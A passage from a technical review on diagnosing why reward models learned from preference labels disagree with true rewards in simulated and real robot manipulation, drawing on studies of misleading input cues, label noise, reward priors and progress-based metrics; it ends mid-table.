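When the learned and true rewards disagree, the cause could be too few labels, wrong labels, a missing or misleading input, or a policy that never found the behaviour the reward favours. These faults can produce similar curves but need different repairs, and collecting more labels, the obvious repair, helps with only some of them.

### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

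*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied several of these faults on simulated robot arms. It focused on *reward misidentification*, in which a model fits the preference labels with features that don't determine the true reward. The tasks include Reacher, where the arm has to move its fingertip to a target, Feeding, where a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and Itch Scratching, where a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

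To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers took an expert policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. Their largest dataset had 324 trajectories and a label for each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward network to the labels and then trained a new policy on its output for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs, and each cell with two numbers gives the new policy first and the expert second:

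| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The reward models ordered nearly all new pairs correctly, yet the policies trained on them did badly. The high accuracy is weaker evidence of a good reward model than it seems, because the test trajectories came from the same noisy expert as the training ones. The 52,326 labels also provide less information than their number suggests, because they can only rank the same 324 trajectories.

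In Feeding, almost every trajectory approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the distance $|d|$ grows. In front of the face, $-|d|$ equals $d$, so a model that rewards a larger $d$ fits nearly all the data. Both expressions give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, the true one still gives −10 while the learned one gives +10. As a result, the trained policy moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

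In Reacher, high joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. The reward model correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target. In Itch Scratching, the reward model gave too much weight to the movements of two joints, and the arm turned its last section in circles near the itch.

### Distractors, label noise and missing inputs

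Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and labels to see what made the errors worse. They first removed *distractor features*, which are inputs that the true reward doesn't use. In Reacher, these include the joint angles and speeds. Performance there fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in, and removing all of them greatly improved the policy. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the model incorrectly used the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use.

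A small amount of label noise made the policies far worse. A teacher who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. More data didn't reliably help. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than another that had an accuracy of 98.5% and was trained on fewer labels.

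In Feeding, Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. On the training data, it was 0.136 with noisy labels and 0.165 with perfect ones. On the states that the policies visited, it was 0.164 with noisy labels and 0.130 with perfect ones. They interpret this reversal as a sign that the model trained on noisy labels matches the true reward only where it has data. That may be right, but the reversal is weak evidence because all four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97 and are averages over three runs.

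Missing inputs had the largest effect. When the reward model in Feeding couldn't observe the food, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model could observe the food, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. (That is much higher than the 60% in the table, apparently because the reward network was larger.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The reward model may therefore need inputs that the policy doesn't, even though most implementations give both the same ones.

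This fault was easy to detect. On the training data, the EPIC distance was 0.17 with the food inputs and 0.68 without them, which is close to the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

Itch Scratching was hard for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the inputs needed to work this out, but it still failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect the network learns simple relations that hold throughout a trajectory more readily than one that involves many inputs and matters only at certain moments. Grasping a handle has a similar structure, so a learned reward may well stay flat at the moment of grasping for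 the same reason.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new training or labels, and to find out whether the learned reward is the problem before looking for what is wrong with it.

1. *Rule out harmless differences.* Make sure that the curves aren't a step out of line, and fit a straight line with a positive multiplier to remove scale and constants. Then draw fresh pairs of segments, of the length used in training, from both failed and successful rollouts. If the learned sums order every pair that the teacher could tell apart, the remaining difference in shape is probably harmless. (With human labels, a flat curve may also be an advantage function.)

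2. *Test whether the policy really maximises the learned reward.* Compare its learned return with that of an expert. In all three tasks above, the learned return was higher for the bad policy than for the expert, so the reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues found the opposite on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, with their largest dataset. There the policy had a learned return of 191 and the expert 816, so the reward ranked them correctly and the policy's training had failed. This doesn't fully clear the reward, though, because a better search might still find an overestimate.

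3. *Find the stage where the rewards part.* Average both rewards over each stage of the task and compare how much they change from one stage to the next. Read the true reward's formula first, because some formulas contain jumps. In Sweep Into, a Meta-World task in which the arm sweeps a puck into a hole, the formula printed in *Residual Reward Models* gives at most 4 until the puck is within 5 cm of its target, and 10 from then on. A neural network will tend to smooth out such a jump, so its output may start to rise too early.

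4. *Check whether the labelled segments covered that stage.* The useful number is how many labelled pairs compare the stage with the ones before and after it. In the earlier example, with the gripper on the handle in 45% of segments and the drawer open in 5%, only 4.5% of random pairs compare the two, or about 6 of the 128 labels in one of PEBBLE's sessions. Recompute the labels of those pairs from the true reward to see whether any are wrong, and check whether the model orders the pairs correctly.

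5. *Inspect the disagreement within the ensemble* at that stage.

6. *Change one feature at a time* and see how the learned reward responds.

If the fourth check shows that hardly any labels cover the stage, missing labels are the likely cause. If there are plenty of correct labels but the model orders the pairs incorrectly, the inputs or the network are more likely to be at fault. If the model orders the pairs correctly and the curve is still wrong, the error lies in how the model divides each segment's total reward among its steps.

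On a benchmark, where the true reward is available, the researcher can also test whether the inputs or the labels are at fault by training the same network, with the same inputs, directly on true reward values. If this network is also wrong at the stage where the mismatch appears, better preference labels are unlikely to help. If it's right there, the inputs are sufficient and the fault lies in the labels or in what they cover. This test is inferred from how the two kinds of training differ, and the studies discussed here didn't use it for diagnosis.

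### Disagreement within the ensemble

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Their outputs should agree where the labels determine the reward well and differ elsewhere, so the spread of the outputs is a rough sign of where the labels don't provide enough information.

The raw spread between networks can mislead, because labels on segments of equal length don't change when a constant is added to the reward at every step. For example, three networks might give three successive steps the rewards (0.1, 0.3, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5, 0.9) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.5). The standard deviation is 0.16 at every step, although the networks' rewards change by the same amounts from step to step. Subtracting each network's average over the same set of steps removes the constant differences between them.

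If the networks still disagree widely where the learned reward is wrong, it is reasonable to try new labels at that stage. If they agree on a wrong value, more labels of the same kind will probably repeat the mistake. On the tomato grid, for example, all five networks had learned to reward entering the same cell repeatedly, so low disagreement isn't evidence that the learned reward is right.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses variance in a similar way, although its method learns from demonstrations instead of preferences. In its simulation, a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee without spilling it, while staying close to the table and away from a laptop and a person. The method uses variance to find which of these features the demonstrations left underspecified, then requests new demonstrations that target them. This improved the learned reward in simulation. Knowing which feature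 is uncertain is more useful than knowing which step is, because the researcher can then see what to vary in the next examples.

### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

To find out which inputs a reward network relies on, one can calculate its *gradient saliency*, the derivative of the output with respect to each input:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial \hat r(s,a)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in the state or action. A positive $g_i$ means a small increase in that number raises the learned reward.

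Tien and colleagues plotted these gradients at every step of a rollout from the trained policy. In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's relative position stayed positive throughout. With a correct reward, it would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth. The error is easier to see in this plot than in the reward curve, which keeps rising.

A small gradient can still matter if the input varies a lot, so they also plotted the range of each input. Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.01 for each unit of joint speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, this adds at most 0.05 per step and hardly affects any preference. But an arm that spins at 200 gets an extra 2 per step. Something similar happened in Reacher, where the gradient for joint speed was small but the spinning arm's speed varied enormously.

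Saliency shows only how the output responds to small changes, so Michaud and colleagues used it to form hypotheses and then tested them with *counterfactual inputs*, scenes made by hand to differ in a chosen way. In their grid world, the true reward depended on whether the agent's position after a step matched the goal's position before it. The gradients showed that the network depended almost entirely on the image after the step. They suspected that its output depended only on whether a goal block was visible, and the hand-made scenes described earlier confirmed this. In a scene with many goal blocks, the output was even strongly negative.

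They also tested two Atari games, blurring one part of the image at a time and recording how much the network's output changed. In Seaquest, blurring the score display changed the output most. The displayed score changes at the same moment the agent earns a reward, so the network could read the reward off the screen. In Breakout, the score updates one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. A robot's observations can contain similar cues, such as an indicator light that comes on when the task is complete.

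These methods can't predict what a fault will do to the policy. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from Seaquest, the learned reward became very noisy. The true return of a policy trained on it fell from 712 to 540, but the return of a policy trained on the true reward fell even more, from 1,746 to 934. The researchers also warn that a clean saliency map doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

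In manipulation tasks, a researcher can run the counterfactual test directly in the simulator. Suppose the learned reward is −0.2 when the gripper rests on the handle of a shut drawer and 0.9 when the gripper and drawer have both moved back. The researcher tests two more states, one with only the gripper moved back and one with only the drawer open. If the reward is 0.6 in the first and 0.0 in the second, it depends mainly on the gripper, and an arm that slips off the handle and moves back while the drawer stays shut will still collect most of the reward.

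Resetting the simulator is a safer way to make such changes than editing the state by hand. Meta-World's state includes the measurements from the previous step, so changing only the current drawer position makes the drawer appear to have jumped. The training data contained no such states, so the network's output on them may be arbitrary. *GIFT* (2026), a method for adapting learned rewards to new situations, treats unreliable output on novel inputs and a misspecified reward as separate kinds of failure. A strange output on an impossible state isn't evidence that the learned reward has either problem on states the robot can actually reach.

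### Swapping colours and backgrounds

A more recent study repeats these findings on manipulation with a counterfactual test built into its design. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, gave a robot arm two cubes and had the teacher prefer whichever behaviour handled the larger one. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. It was red for picking and pulling, and blue for pushing and placing. For the test, the researchers swapped the colours. The table shows how many pairs the reward models ordered correctly when they learned from camera images:

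| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks together, swapped | Four tasks and reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

A model that had learned nothing would get about half the pairs right, so the pulling model, with an accuracy of 5%, must have learned a rule that the swap reversed, presumably to follow the red cube. The effect was weaker when the model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. Accuracy then fell from 98% to 54% on picking, and only from 100% to 99% on pushing. A perfect correlation in the training data therefore doesn't always produce the error, and the swap is needed to check whether it has.

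The same thing happened in Meta-World when the researchers gave good and bad trajectories different background colours. After they swapped the backgrounds, a standard reward model ordered only 23% of pairs correctly in Push, where a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal, and 11% in a version of the task with a wall in the way.

Tien and colleagues found correlations in data they hadn't designed to mislead, while Hwang and colleagues created theirs on purpose. Their results show how badly a reward model can fail, but not how often this happens with ordinary data. The study also supports using swapped accuracy as a warning. On Meta-World, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs correlated with the policy's success at 0.92, though across only four training methods.

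### From pattern to likely cause

The table lists what each pattern most often suggests. Entries marked "inference" follow from how the methods work and still need a direct test.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises without task progress | An input that moved together with progress in the training data | Change that input alone, for example by moving the gripper without the drawer | Study: Tien and colleagues, Feeding |
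| Flat stretch at grasping or contact | The model lacks an input or can't combine several of them | Add a contact or grasp indicator and refit | Study: Tien and colleagues, Itch Scratching (for the cause and the added input) |
| Peak before success | Few labels compare the peak with success | Count those pairs, add more and refit | Inference |
| Credit smeared over a segment | The labels constrain only the segment's sum | Compare sums over windows of segment length, then refit on shorter segments | Inference |
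| Ensemble members disagree | Few informative labels at that stage | Add labels there and see whether the spread shrinks | Inference for preferences; *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses variance with demonstrations |
| Ensemble members agree on a wrong value | All members use the same misleading cue | Reverse the suspected cue | Study on the tomato grid; inference for robot arms |
| Predictions reverse with a new colour or background | A visual cue that matched the labels | Swap the cue and leave the behaviour unchanged | Study: Hwang and colleagues |
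| Expert has a higher learned return than the trained policy | The policy's training failed | Train again on the same reward, for longer or with other settings | Study for the pattern: Tien and colleagues, HalfCheetah; inference for the test |
| Reward stops responding to new labels | The reward network's gradients have vanished | Log the size of the gradients | Study: *Residual Reward Models* |

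Smeared credit is the hardest of these causes to recognise because the learned reward still fits the labels almost perfectly. Suppose the true reward is 10 on the step when the gripper closes on the handle and 0 on the nine steps before it. A learned reward of 1 on all ten steps gives the segment the same sum. A segment that ends just before the grasp would expose the error, with a learned sum near 10 and a true sum of 0, but the labelled data may contain few such segments. An agent trained on this reward could hover in front of the handle and collect 1 per step without grasping it.

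The same curve can also have two causes at once. A reward that peaks when the gripper touches the handle produces policies that stay there, so they supply few clips of an open drawer for the next labelling session. Adding labels from a scripted expert's rollouts breaks this cycle and tests the explanation, because if the reward still peaks at the handle, missing labels weren't the whole cause.

### Repairing inputs and misleading cues

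When the reward model lacks information, the most effective repair is to supply it. Giving the model the food inputs raised success in Feeding from 4% to 97%. This is easy in a simulator, because the reward model can receive measurements that the policy will never have. Adding a grasp or contact indicator is a similar repair for stretches where the learned reward is flat, but it requires knowing in advance which event matters.

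If a misleading cue causes the mismatch, adding similar labels helps little. When Hwang and colleagues increased the labels for two tasks from 200 to 2,000 each, using the numerical inputs, accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose only from 57% to 69%. Data that breaks the correlation is more useful. When one model learned all four tasks from images, with red as the right colour in two and blue in the other two, accuracy on pulling rose from 5% to 59%.

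Their own repair, ReCouPLe, asks the teacher for a short reason along with the preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward network turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

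The reward is the sum of two contributions, one from the part that lies along the reason and one from the other part. Training makes the first contribution explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second contribution to be equal for both trajectories. Colour can then influence the preference only if it affects the part along the reason.

With 2,000 labels per task, adding reasons raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 69% to 91%. With 1,000 labels per task, only a quarter of which had reasons, accuracy was 78%, against 54% for a standard model without reasons. In the Meta-World tests with swapped backgrounds, the looser version raised accuracy from 23% to 79% and from 11% to 90%. These are large effects, but a program generated all the reasons from the true reward. In the cube tasks, every label also came with the same correct reason, which nearly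 reveals the answer. People's reasons would be less consistent and sometimes wrong.

### Choosing better comparisons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to prevent the same kind of error by choosing better comparisons in the offline setting, where the behaviour comes from a fixed dataset. They built six small grid tasks, each with a misleading cue. In several, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The agent in the dataset usually stops only at the goal, so calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In other tasks, the goal is in the same place or has the same colour in 90% of the training scenes.

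The paper's remedy, IMPEC, keeps the labelled rollouts in a single ranked list. It selects the new rollout whose position in the list would reveal the most about the network's weights, then finds that position by repeated comparison. If the list has 31 rollouts and no ties, five comparisons are enough to order a new rollout relative to all 31, whereas ordinary pairwise labelling would get five labels from the same effort.

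In a task with a lava barrier, the average return over five runs was 17.7 (standard deviation 2.0) with IMPEC and 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) with standard preference learning. The difference came mostly from how often a run settled on the misleading cue, so a single run of either method would have been weak evidence. IMPEC also had clearly higher averages in three other tasks, but hardly any advantage when the agent had to fetch a key or go to a door. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and results from a small grid may not carry over to a robot arm.

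With the ranked list, one wrong answer can also produce many wrong labels. If a new rollout is better than all 31 in the list and the teacher gets only the first comparison wrong, the rollout ends up just below the middle one, and 16 labels are wrong. A few wrong labels did a lot of damage in Feeding, so this could be a serious weakness with human teachers.

Choosing queries by disagreement can also make preference labels less reliable. *S-EPOA* (2024) found that people's choices between two clips matched the true reward less often as the clips' returns got closer. The paper adds that this problem can be particularly severe when a method prioritises informative queries. It is therefore better to compare a suspicious stage of a manipulation task with something clearly different than with a near copy. For instance, if the learned reward peaks at the handle, it is useful to compare a clip of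 the gripper resting there with one of the drawer fully open.

### Adding a prior reward

When labels are scarce or unreliable, the researcher can supply part of the reward by hand. *Residual Reward Models* adds a learned correction $r'$ to a fixed prior reward $r^0$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The network that computes the correction also receives the prior's value as an input. For Meta-World, the simplest prior is the negative sum of the distances from gripper to object and from object to target. Other priors came from code written by GPT-5 and from a reward learned from 50 demonstrations.

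On two Meta-World tasks, policies trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the learned correction, they reached 100%, even when the prior rewarded only moving the gripper to the object. Such a prior guides an untrained arm before the labels can, and helps produce clips in which the object moves.

The effect was largest with a teacher who makes mistakes. The table shows success rates on Button Press:

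| Teacher | No prior | Distance prior | GPT-5 prior | Demonstration prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry noise | 72% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% of labels wrong | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 15% of labels wrong | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

The first row uses PEBBLE as the underlying method, while the other two use a different method with longer training, so only comparisons within a row are fair. A good prior almost cancels the effect of 10% wrong labels, but with 15% wrong labels the arm still fails half the time, even with the best prior.

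The prior also helped when policies trained in simulation were run on a real arm. This prior rewarded only approaching the cube. After 800,000 training steps, the arm could pick up the cube and bring it to a target 95% of the time with the prior and never without it. The prior mattered much less in the easier task of pushing the cube, where the arm succeeded 95% of the time with it and 90% without it.

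A wrong prior doesn't always prevent learning. In one test the researchers reversed the sign of the distance prior, which then rewarded staying away from the button, and the arm still learned to press it every time. The correction had learned to treat low prior values as favourable. On Door Unlock, however, a reversed prior slowed learning compared with PEBBLE. The correction also can't undo every error in the prior, because its output stays between −1 and 1 and can therefore change the difference between two steps by at most 2. If the prior favours the wrong step by 3, no labels can reverse their order.

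The reward learned from demonstrations led to 100% success on Button Press when used as a fixed prior. When the researchers instead continued training the same network on preferences, success stalled at 20%. The network's gradients had dropped almost to zero when preference training began, so the new labels barely changed it. The paper attributes this to the switch between two loss functions. Outputs stuck at the flat end of a tanh or similar bounding function could have the same effect, and plotting the outputs before they pass through that function would show whether this happened.

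After adding a prior, the researcher should plot the prior and the correction separately as well as their sum. If the prior alone already matches the true reward in the plotted rollouts, the sum may match it too, even though the correction has learned nothing.

### Repairs that failed

One of the two repairs Tien and colleagues tried was to subtract a penalty for behaviour unlike the training data. They measured this with a network trained beforehand to distinguish such behaviour from the training data. Performance didn't improve at any penalty strength they tried, and they report that the reward became easier to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues successfully used a penalty with the same purpose on other tasks. One difference is that Tien and colleagues never updated the network behind their penalty, so the agent could learn unfamiliar behaviour that the network misclassified as familiar.

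They also collected labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the newest policy, labelled them against each other and the old data, and briefly retrained the reward and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. PBRR also labels the newest policy's behaviour and did much better on its own tasks, but it starts from a hand-written reward and limits how far the labels can change it. Labelling the current policy's behaviour is therefore a sensible repair to try, but the researcher has to repeat the second check afterwards, because a fall in test error doesn't show that the repair worked.

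## Checking a learned reward when the true reward is flawed or unavailable

The checks so far treat the benchmark's true reward as correct, but it is only a formula someone wrote to guide training. If the formula is poor, a learned reward can match it closely and still train a useless policy. A physical robot usually has no such formula. In both cases the researcher needs another reference, such as task success or people's rankings.

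### When a high return isn't success

Meta-World's first reward functions are an example of a poor standard for checking a learned reward. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), Yu and colleagues first wrote a reward for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. It was based on a fixed sequence of steps: move above the object and open the gripper, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal and descend again. They adapted this reward to the other tasks by removing the steps that a task didn't need. The adapted rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others, maximising them never produced a policy with a high success rate.

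If a reward model reproduced one of these faulty rewards exactly, every correlation with the true reward would be 1 and every distance would be 0, but a policy trained on it would still fail. Researchers can check for this problem beforehand by training an agent directly on the true reward and measuring its success rate. If the agent earns a high return but rarely succeeds, agreement with that reward is not worth measuring.

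The first rewards also depended on whether the gripper had already closed on the object, so that it would stay closed. The same state could therefore receive different rewards. PEBBLE's network takes only the current state and action as input, so it could not match such a reward exactly, however many labels it had.

The benchmark's developers later wrote new rewards for all 50 tasks. They wanted PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to reach a high success rate within 20 million steps. They also wanted the rewards to have similar scales, need no memory and not favour movements irrelevant to success. PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, so the true reward may still be a doubtful standard on a few.

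For a time, researchers unknowingly compared results across the two versions of Meta-World's rewards because nobody had documented the change. McLean and colleagues found that one method, PaCo, succeeded 26% of the time on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones. A paper that reports agreement with the "true reward" should therefore name the version. The version can also affect the labels. The old pick-and-place reward reached about 1,200 per step and the new one reaches 10, so a teacher with Bradley-Terry noise would make far fewer mistakes with the old one.

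The newer rewards can still rank policies differently than success rates do. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained policies on six Meta-World tasks with PPL, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. On Door Open, PPL earned the highest return of the methods they compared, but a method that does learn a reward succeeded more often on all four of their datasets, with success rates of 59% against PPL's 49% on one and 44% against 34% on another. Cho and colleagues suspect that policies can exploit the true reward because it is imprecisely designed.

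Under the formula for Drawer Open, a failure can earn more than a success. Suppose two arms both earn 4 per step until they have moved the drawer. The first takes 50 steps to pull it to 3.5 cm from its target, then stays there, failing the task but earning about 9.8 per step. The second takes 100 steps to open the drawer fully, then earns 10 per step. Over 500 steps, the first arm's return is $200 + 4{,}410 = 4{,}610$ and the second's is $400 + 4{,}000 = 4{,}400$. The first arm's return is higher because it moved the drawer sooner.

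This fault probably affects the order of mediocre policies more than it affects the best one. To generate their labels, Cho and colleagues trained SAC agents that succeeded 100% of the time, presumably on the same true rewards. But most policies in a comparison of learning methods are mediocre, so the success rate belongs next to the return. A learned reward that put the second arm above the first would agree less with the true reward and more with the task. (A similar explanation is possible for RL-SaLLM-F, which succeeded more often than PEBBLE with a reward that matched the benchmark's less closely.)

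### When people disagree with a hand-written reward

A success criterion doesn't help if the fault is in how the robot moves. The walker in PEBBLE that walked on one leg earned the maximum score, and it would also have passed a speed threshold. Someone had to watch it to notice the problem, so human judgement is the right reference in this case.

Merk, Geles and colleagues, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured how often a hand-written reward agrees with such a judgement. Their task was the powerloop, in which a drone flies vertical loops. The reward was 0.5 times the drone's speed along a target circle, minus 3 times its distance from the plane of the circle, minus small penalties for jerky commands. One person watched pairs of 1.25-second clips from a simulator and picked the better one. After discarding 64 pairs that this person couldn't judge, the researchers had 1,000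 labels:

| | Person preferred clip 1 | Person preferred clip 2 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the reward's ranking matched the person's on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This corresponds to a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.21.

Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the reward, which doesn't capture qualities such as smoothness and timing as a viewer sees them. Human error alone probably doesn't explain it, because the person would have had to choose wrongly on 39% of the pairs. If the person made random mistakes on 20% of the pairs, the reward would be correct on 68% of all pairs, which is still poor.

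The choice of pairs could also explain some of the disagreement. The researchers selected many of them because the networks in the reward ensemble disagreed about which clip was better. Such pairs are often close, so even two careful people would agree on them less often than on random pairs. The 60.7% therefore doesn't show how often the reward would score a botched loop above a clean one.

Human judgement also has gaps. Merk and colleagues point out that viewers can't see thrust commands or angular velocities, and that a manoeuvre looks different from another camera angle. The penalties for jerky commands protect the hardware, but a person watching a short clip may not notice when a flight incurs them. For this task, a human ranking is the right reference for how the flight looks, but the researcher should check the control signals separately.

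A policy trained on the person's labels flew powerloops with a real drone. This shows that the labels were good enough to learn from, but not that they were better than the hand-written reward, because a policy trained on that reward also flew the manoeuvre. The same person labelled the clips and chose which version of the policy to fly. A comparison by several new people, who didn't know which policy had flown which flight, would be more convincing.

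Asking those people to judge some pairs twice would also show how much agreement is possible. Suppose someone repeats their choice 80% of the time and the changes are due to random error. Each choice then has about an 11% chance of being an error, so even a reward that captured this person's taste perfectly would agree with only about 89% of their choices.

### What a researcher can measure on a real robot

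A real robot doesn't provide a true reward, but the researcher can record its rollouts and have people judge them. The rollouts should come from several policies, including poor ones, and the reward model should not have trained on them.

A human ranking contains the most information. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can compare it directly with the learned returns, and the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient needs only a set of preferred and a set of rejected rollouts. Ranking takes less work than the number of pairs suggests. Twenty rollouts form 190 pairs, but if the person's choices are consistent, sorting the rollouts takes at most 69 comparisons. The remaining pairs follow from the order. (A few repeated comparisons are still worthwhile, because sorting hides inconsistent choices.)

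Success labels require only one judgement per rollout, and people are less likely to disagree about them. A simple measure is how often a success has a higher learned reward than a failure, across all pairs of one success and one failure. Ten successes and ten failures give 190 pairs of rollouts, of which 100 are mixed. The other 90 contain two successes or two failures, so the labels can't be used to check how the reward ranks them. This is a serious gap early in training, when every rollout fails and the reward has to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

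When even success labels are scarce, researchers often use time. If a video shows an expert completing a task, later frames should generally show more progress than earlier ones. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, turned this idea into a score called *Value-Order Correlation* (VOC). For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ on the $T$ frames of a video,

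$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank correlation}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big)$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise at every frame and −1 if they fall at every frame. For example, predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, so their VOC is 0.9 when computed with Spearman's correlation.

### Why rising with time isn't enough

A reward equal to $t/T$ at frame $t$ measures only elapsed time, but its VOC is 1 on every video, so it looks like a perfect reward on successful ones.

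Ma and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Their method, GVL, prompts a vision-language model to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each of 30 frames. When the frames were in order, the estimates rose steadily whatever the video showed, and successes and failures had similar VOC distributions. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and identifies only the first, so that the model has to estimate progress from their content. With shuffling, the VOC scores for failures spread evenly over the range, and their distribution clearly differed from that of successes.

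A correct reward can also have a lower VOC than one that only tracks elapsed time. In the earlier example, an arm opens a drawer in 100 steps and holds it open for 400. A learned reward identical to the true one would have a VOC of about 0.70 if the steps of the hold count as ties, and about 0.49 if tiny fluctuations put them in random order. Ma and colleagues warn that VOC is unsuitable for tasks such as wiping or stirring, in which the frames have no unique order. The frames of a hold have no unique order either.

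VOC also ignores how high the reward is, because it depends only on the order of the rewards within one video. In the earlier example of a gripper that slipped off the handle, the learned reward rose at every step of both the failed and the successful rollout. VOC is therefore 1 for both, even though the failed rollout ends with the higher reward.

The researcher therefore needs failed rollouts, but computing VOC on them is not enough. If an arm moves steadily closer to the handle but never grips it, the reward should rise throughout, so VOC should be near 1 even though the arm fails. It is more useful to compare rollouts and check that a failure ends with a lower reward than a success. If the arm undoes its own progress, the reward should fall at that moment.

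Ma and colleagues tested VOC as a success detector on six simulated two-armed tasks, using a policy that succeeded about half the time. They counted an episode as a success if its VOC was above 0.5, which was correct 71% of the time, or 75% when the model also saw one example. This is better than guessing, but it would leave many failures among the episodes counted as successes.

A low VOC may also be due to the videos rather than the model. GVL's average VOC was 0.74 on one large set of robot videos and −0.01 on another, called DROID. In many of the low-scoring DROID videos, the camera angle didn't capture the robot's motion, or something hid much of the arm or the objects it was handling. Researchers who compare two reward models by VOC should at least use the same videos for both.

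Some evidence suggests that VOC predicts whether a model's outputs are useful for training. Ma and colleagues used GVL's estimates to give more weight to demonstrated actions that seemed to make progress, then tested the resulting policies on seven two-armed tasks with real robots. The policies did worse than those trained by ordinary imitation on the two tasks where VOC was below 0.2. On the other five, where VOC was above 0.4, they did better on four and equally well on one. Across all seven, the correlation between VOC and the change in successes was 0.82.

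With ten trials per policy, however, most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The demonstrations were also all successful, so they didn't test whether GVL can recognise failure, which a reward must do when an agent learns by trial and error.

### Testing on successes and failures

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested several reward models on failed rollouts as well as expert videos. Their own model, eVTA0, estimates the probability that the robot will eventually succeed, given a written task and recent camera images. It learns from success labels, not from preferences. At the last step of a rollout, the training target is the outcome. At every earlier step, the target is a prediction for the next step, made by a slowly updated copy of the network. Information about the outcome thus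 spreads backwards through the rollout. (Failures that resemble successes get a final target somewhat above zero.)

Robometer is the model in this comparison most relevant to preference-based learning. It learns to estimate progress from expert demonstrations and also learns from comparisons between trajectories, which lets it use failures. VLAC learns to estimate progress from demonstrations. GVL and TOPReward use existing vision-language models without further training.

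Wu and colleagues ran two kinds of test on Meta-World and on LIBERO, a collection of 40 simulated manipulation tasks. The first, *temporal consistency*, used 400 expert demonstrations from each benchmark and has two scores, VOC and VROC. VROC measures whether the reward falls when the video runs backwards. A reward that rose steadily with elapsed time, whatever the video showed, would score 1 on VOC and −1 on VROC.

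The second, *outcome distinction*, used 400 rollouts of a trained robot policy on each benchmark. On LIBERO, 201 of them succeeded, and on Meta-World 230 did. One score is the mean squared error between the final prediction and the outcome. The other is a version of Kendall's tau that measures whether successes get higher rewards than failures. In each cell below, the first number is for LIBERO and the second for Meta-World:

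| Model | VOC | VROC | Squared error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
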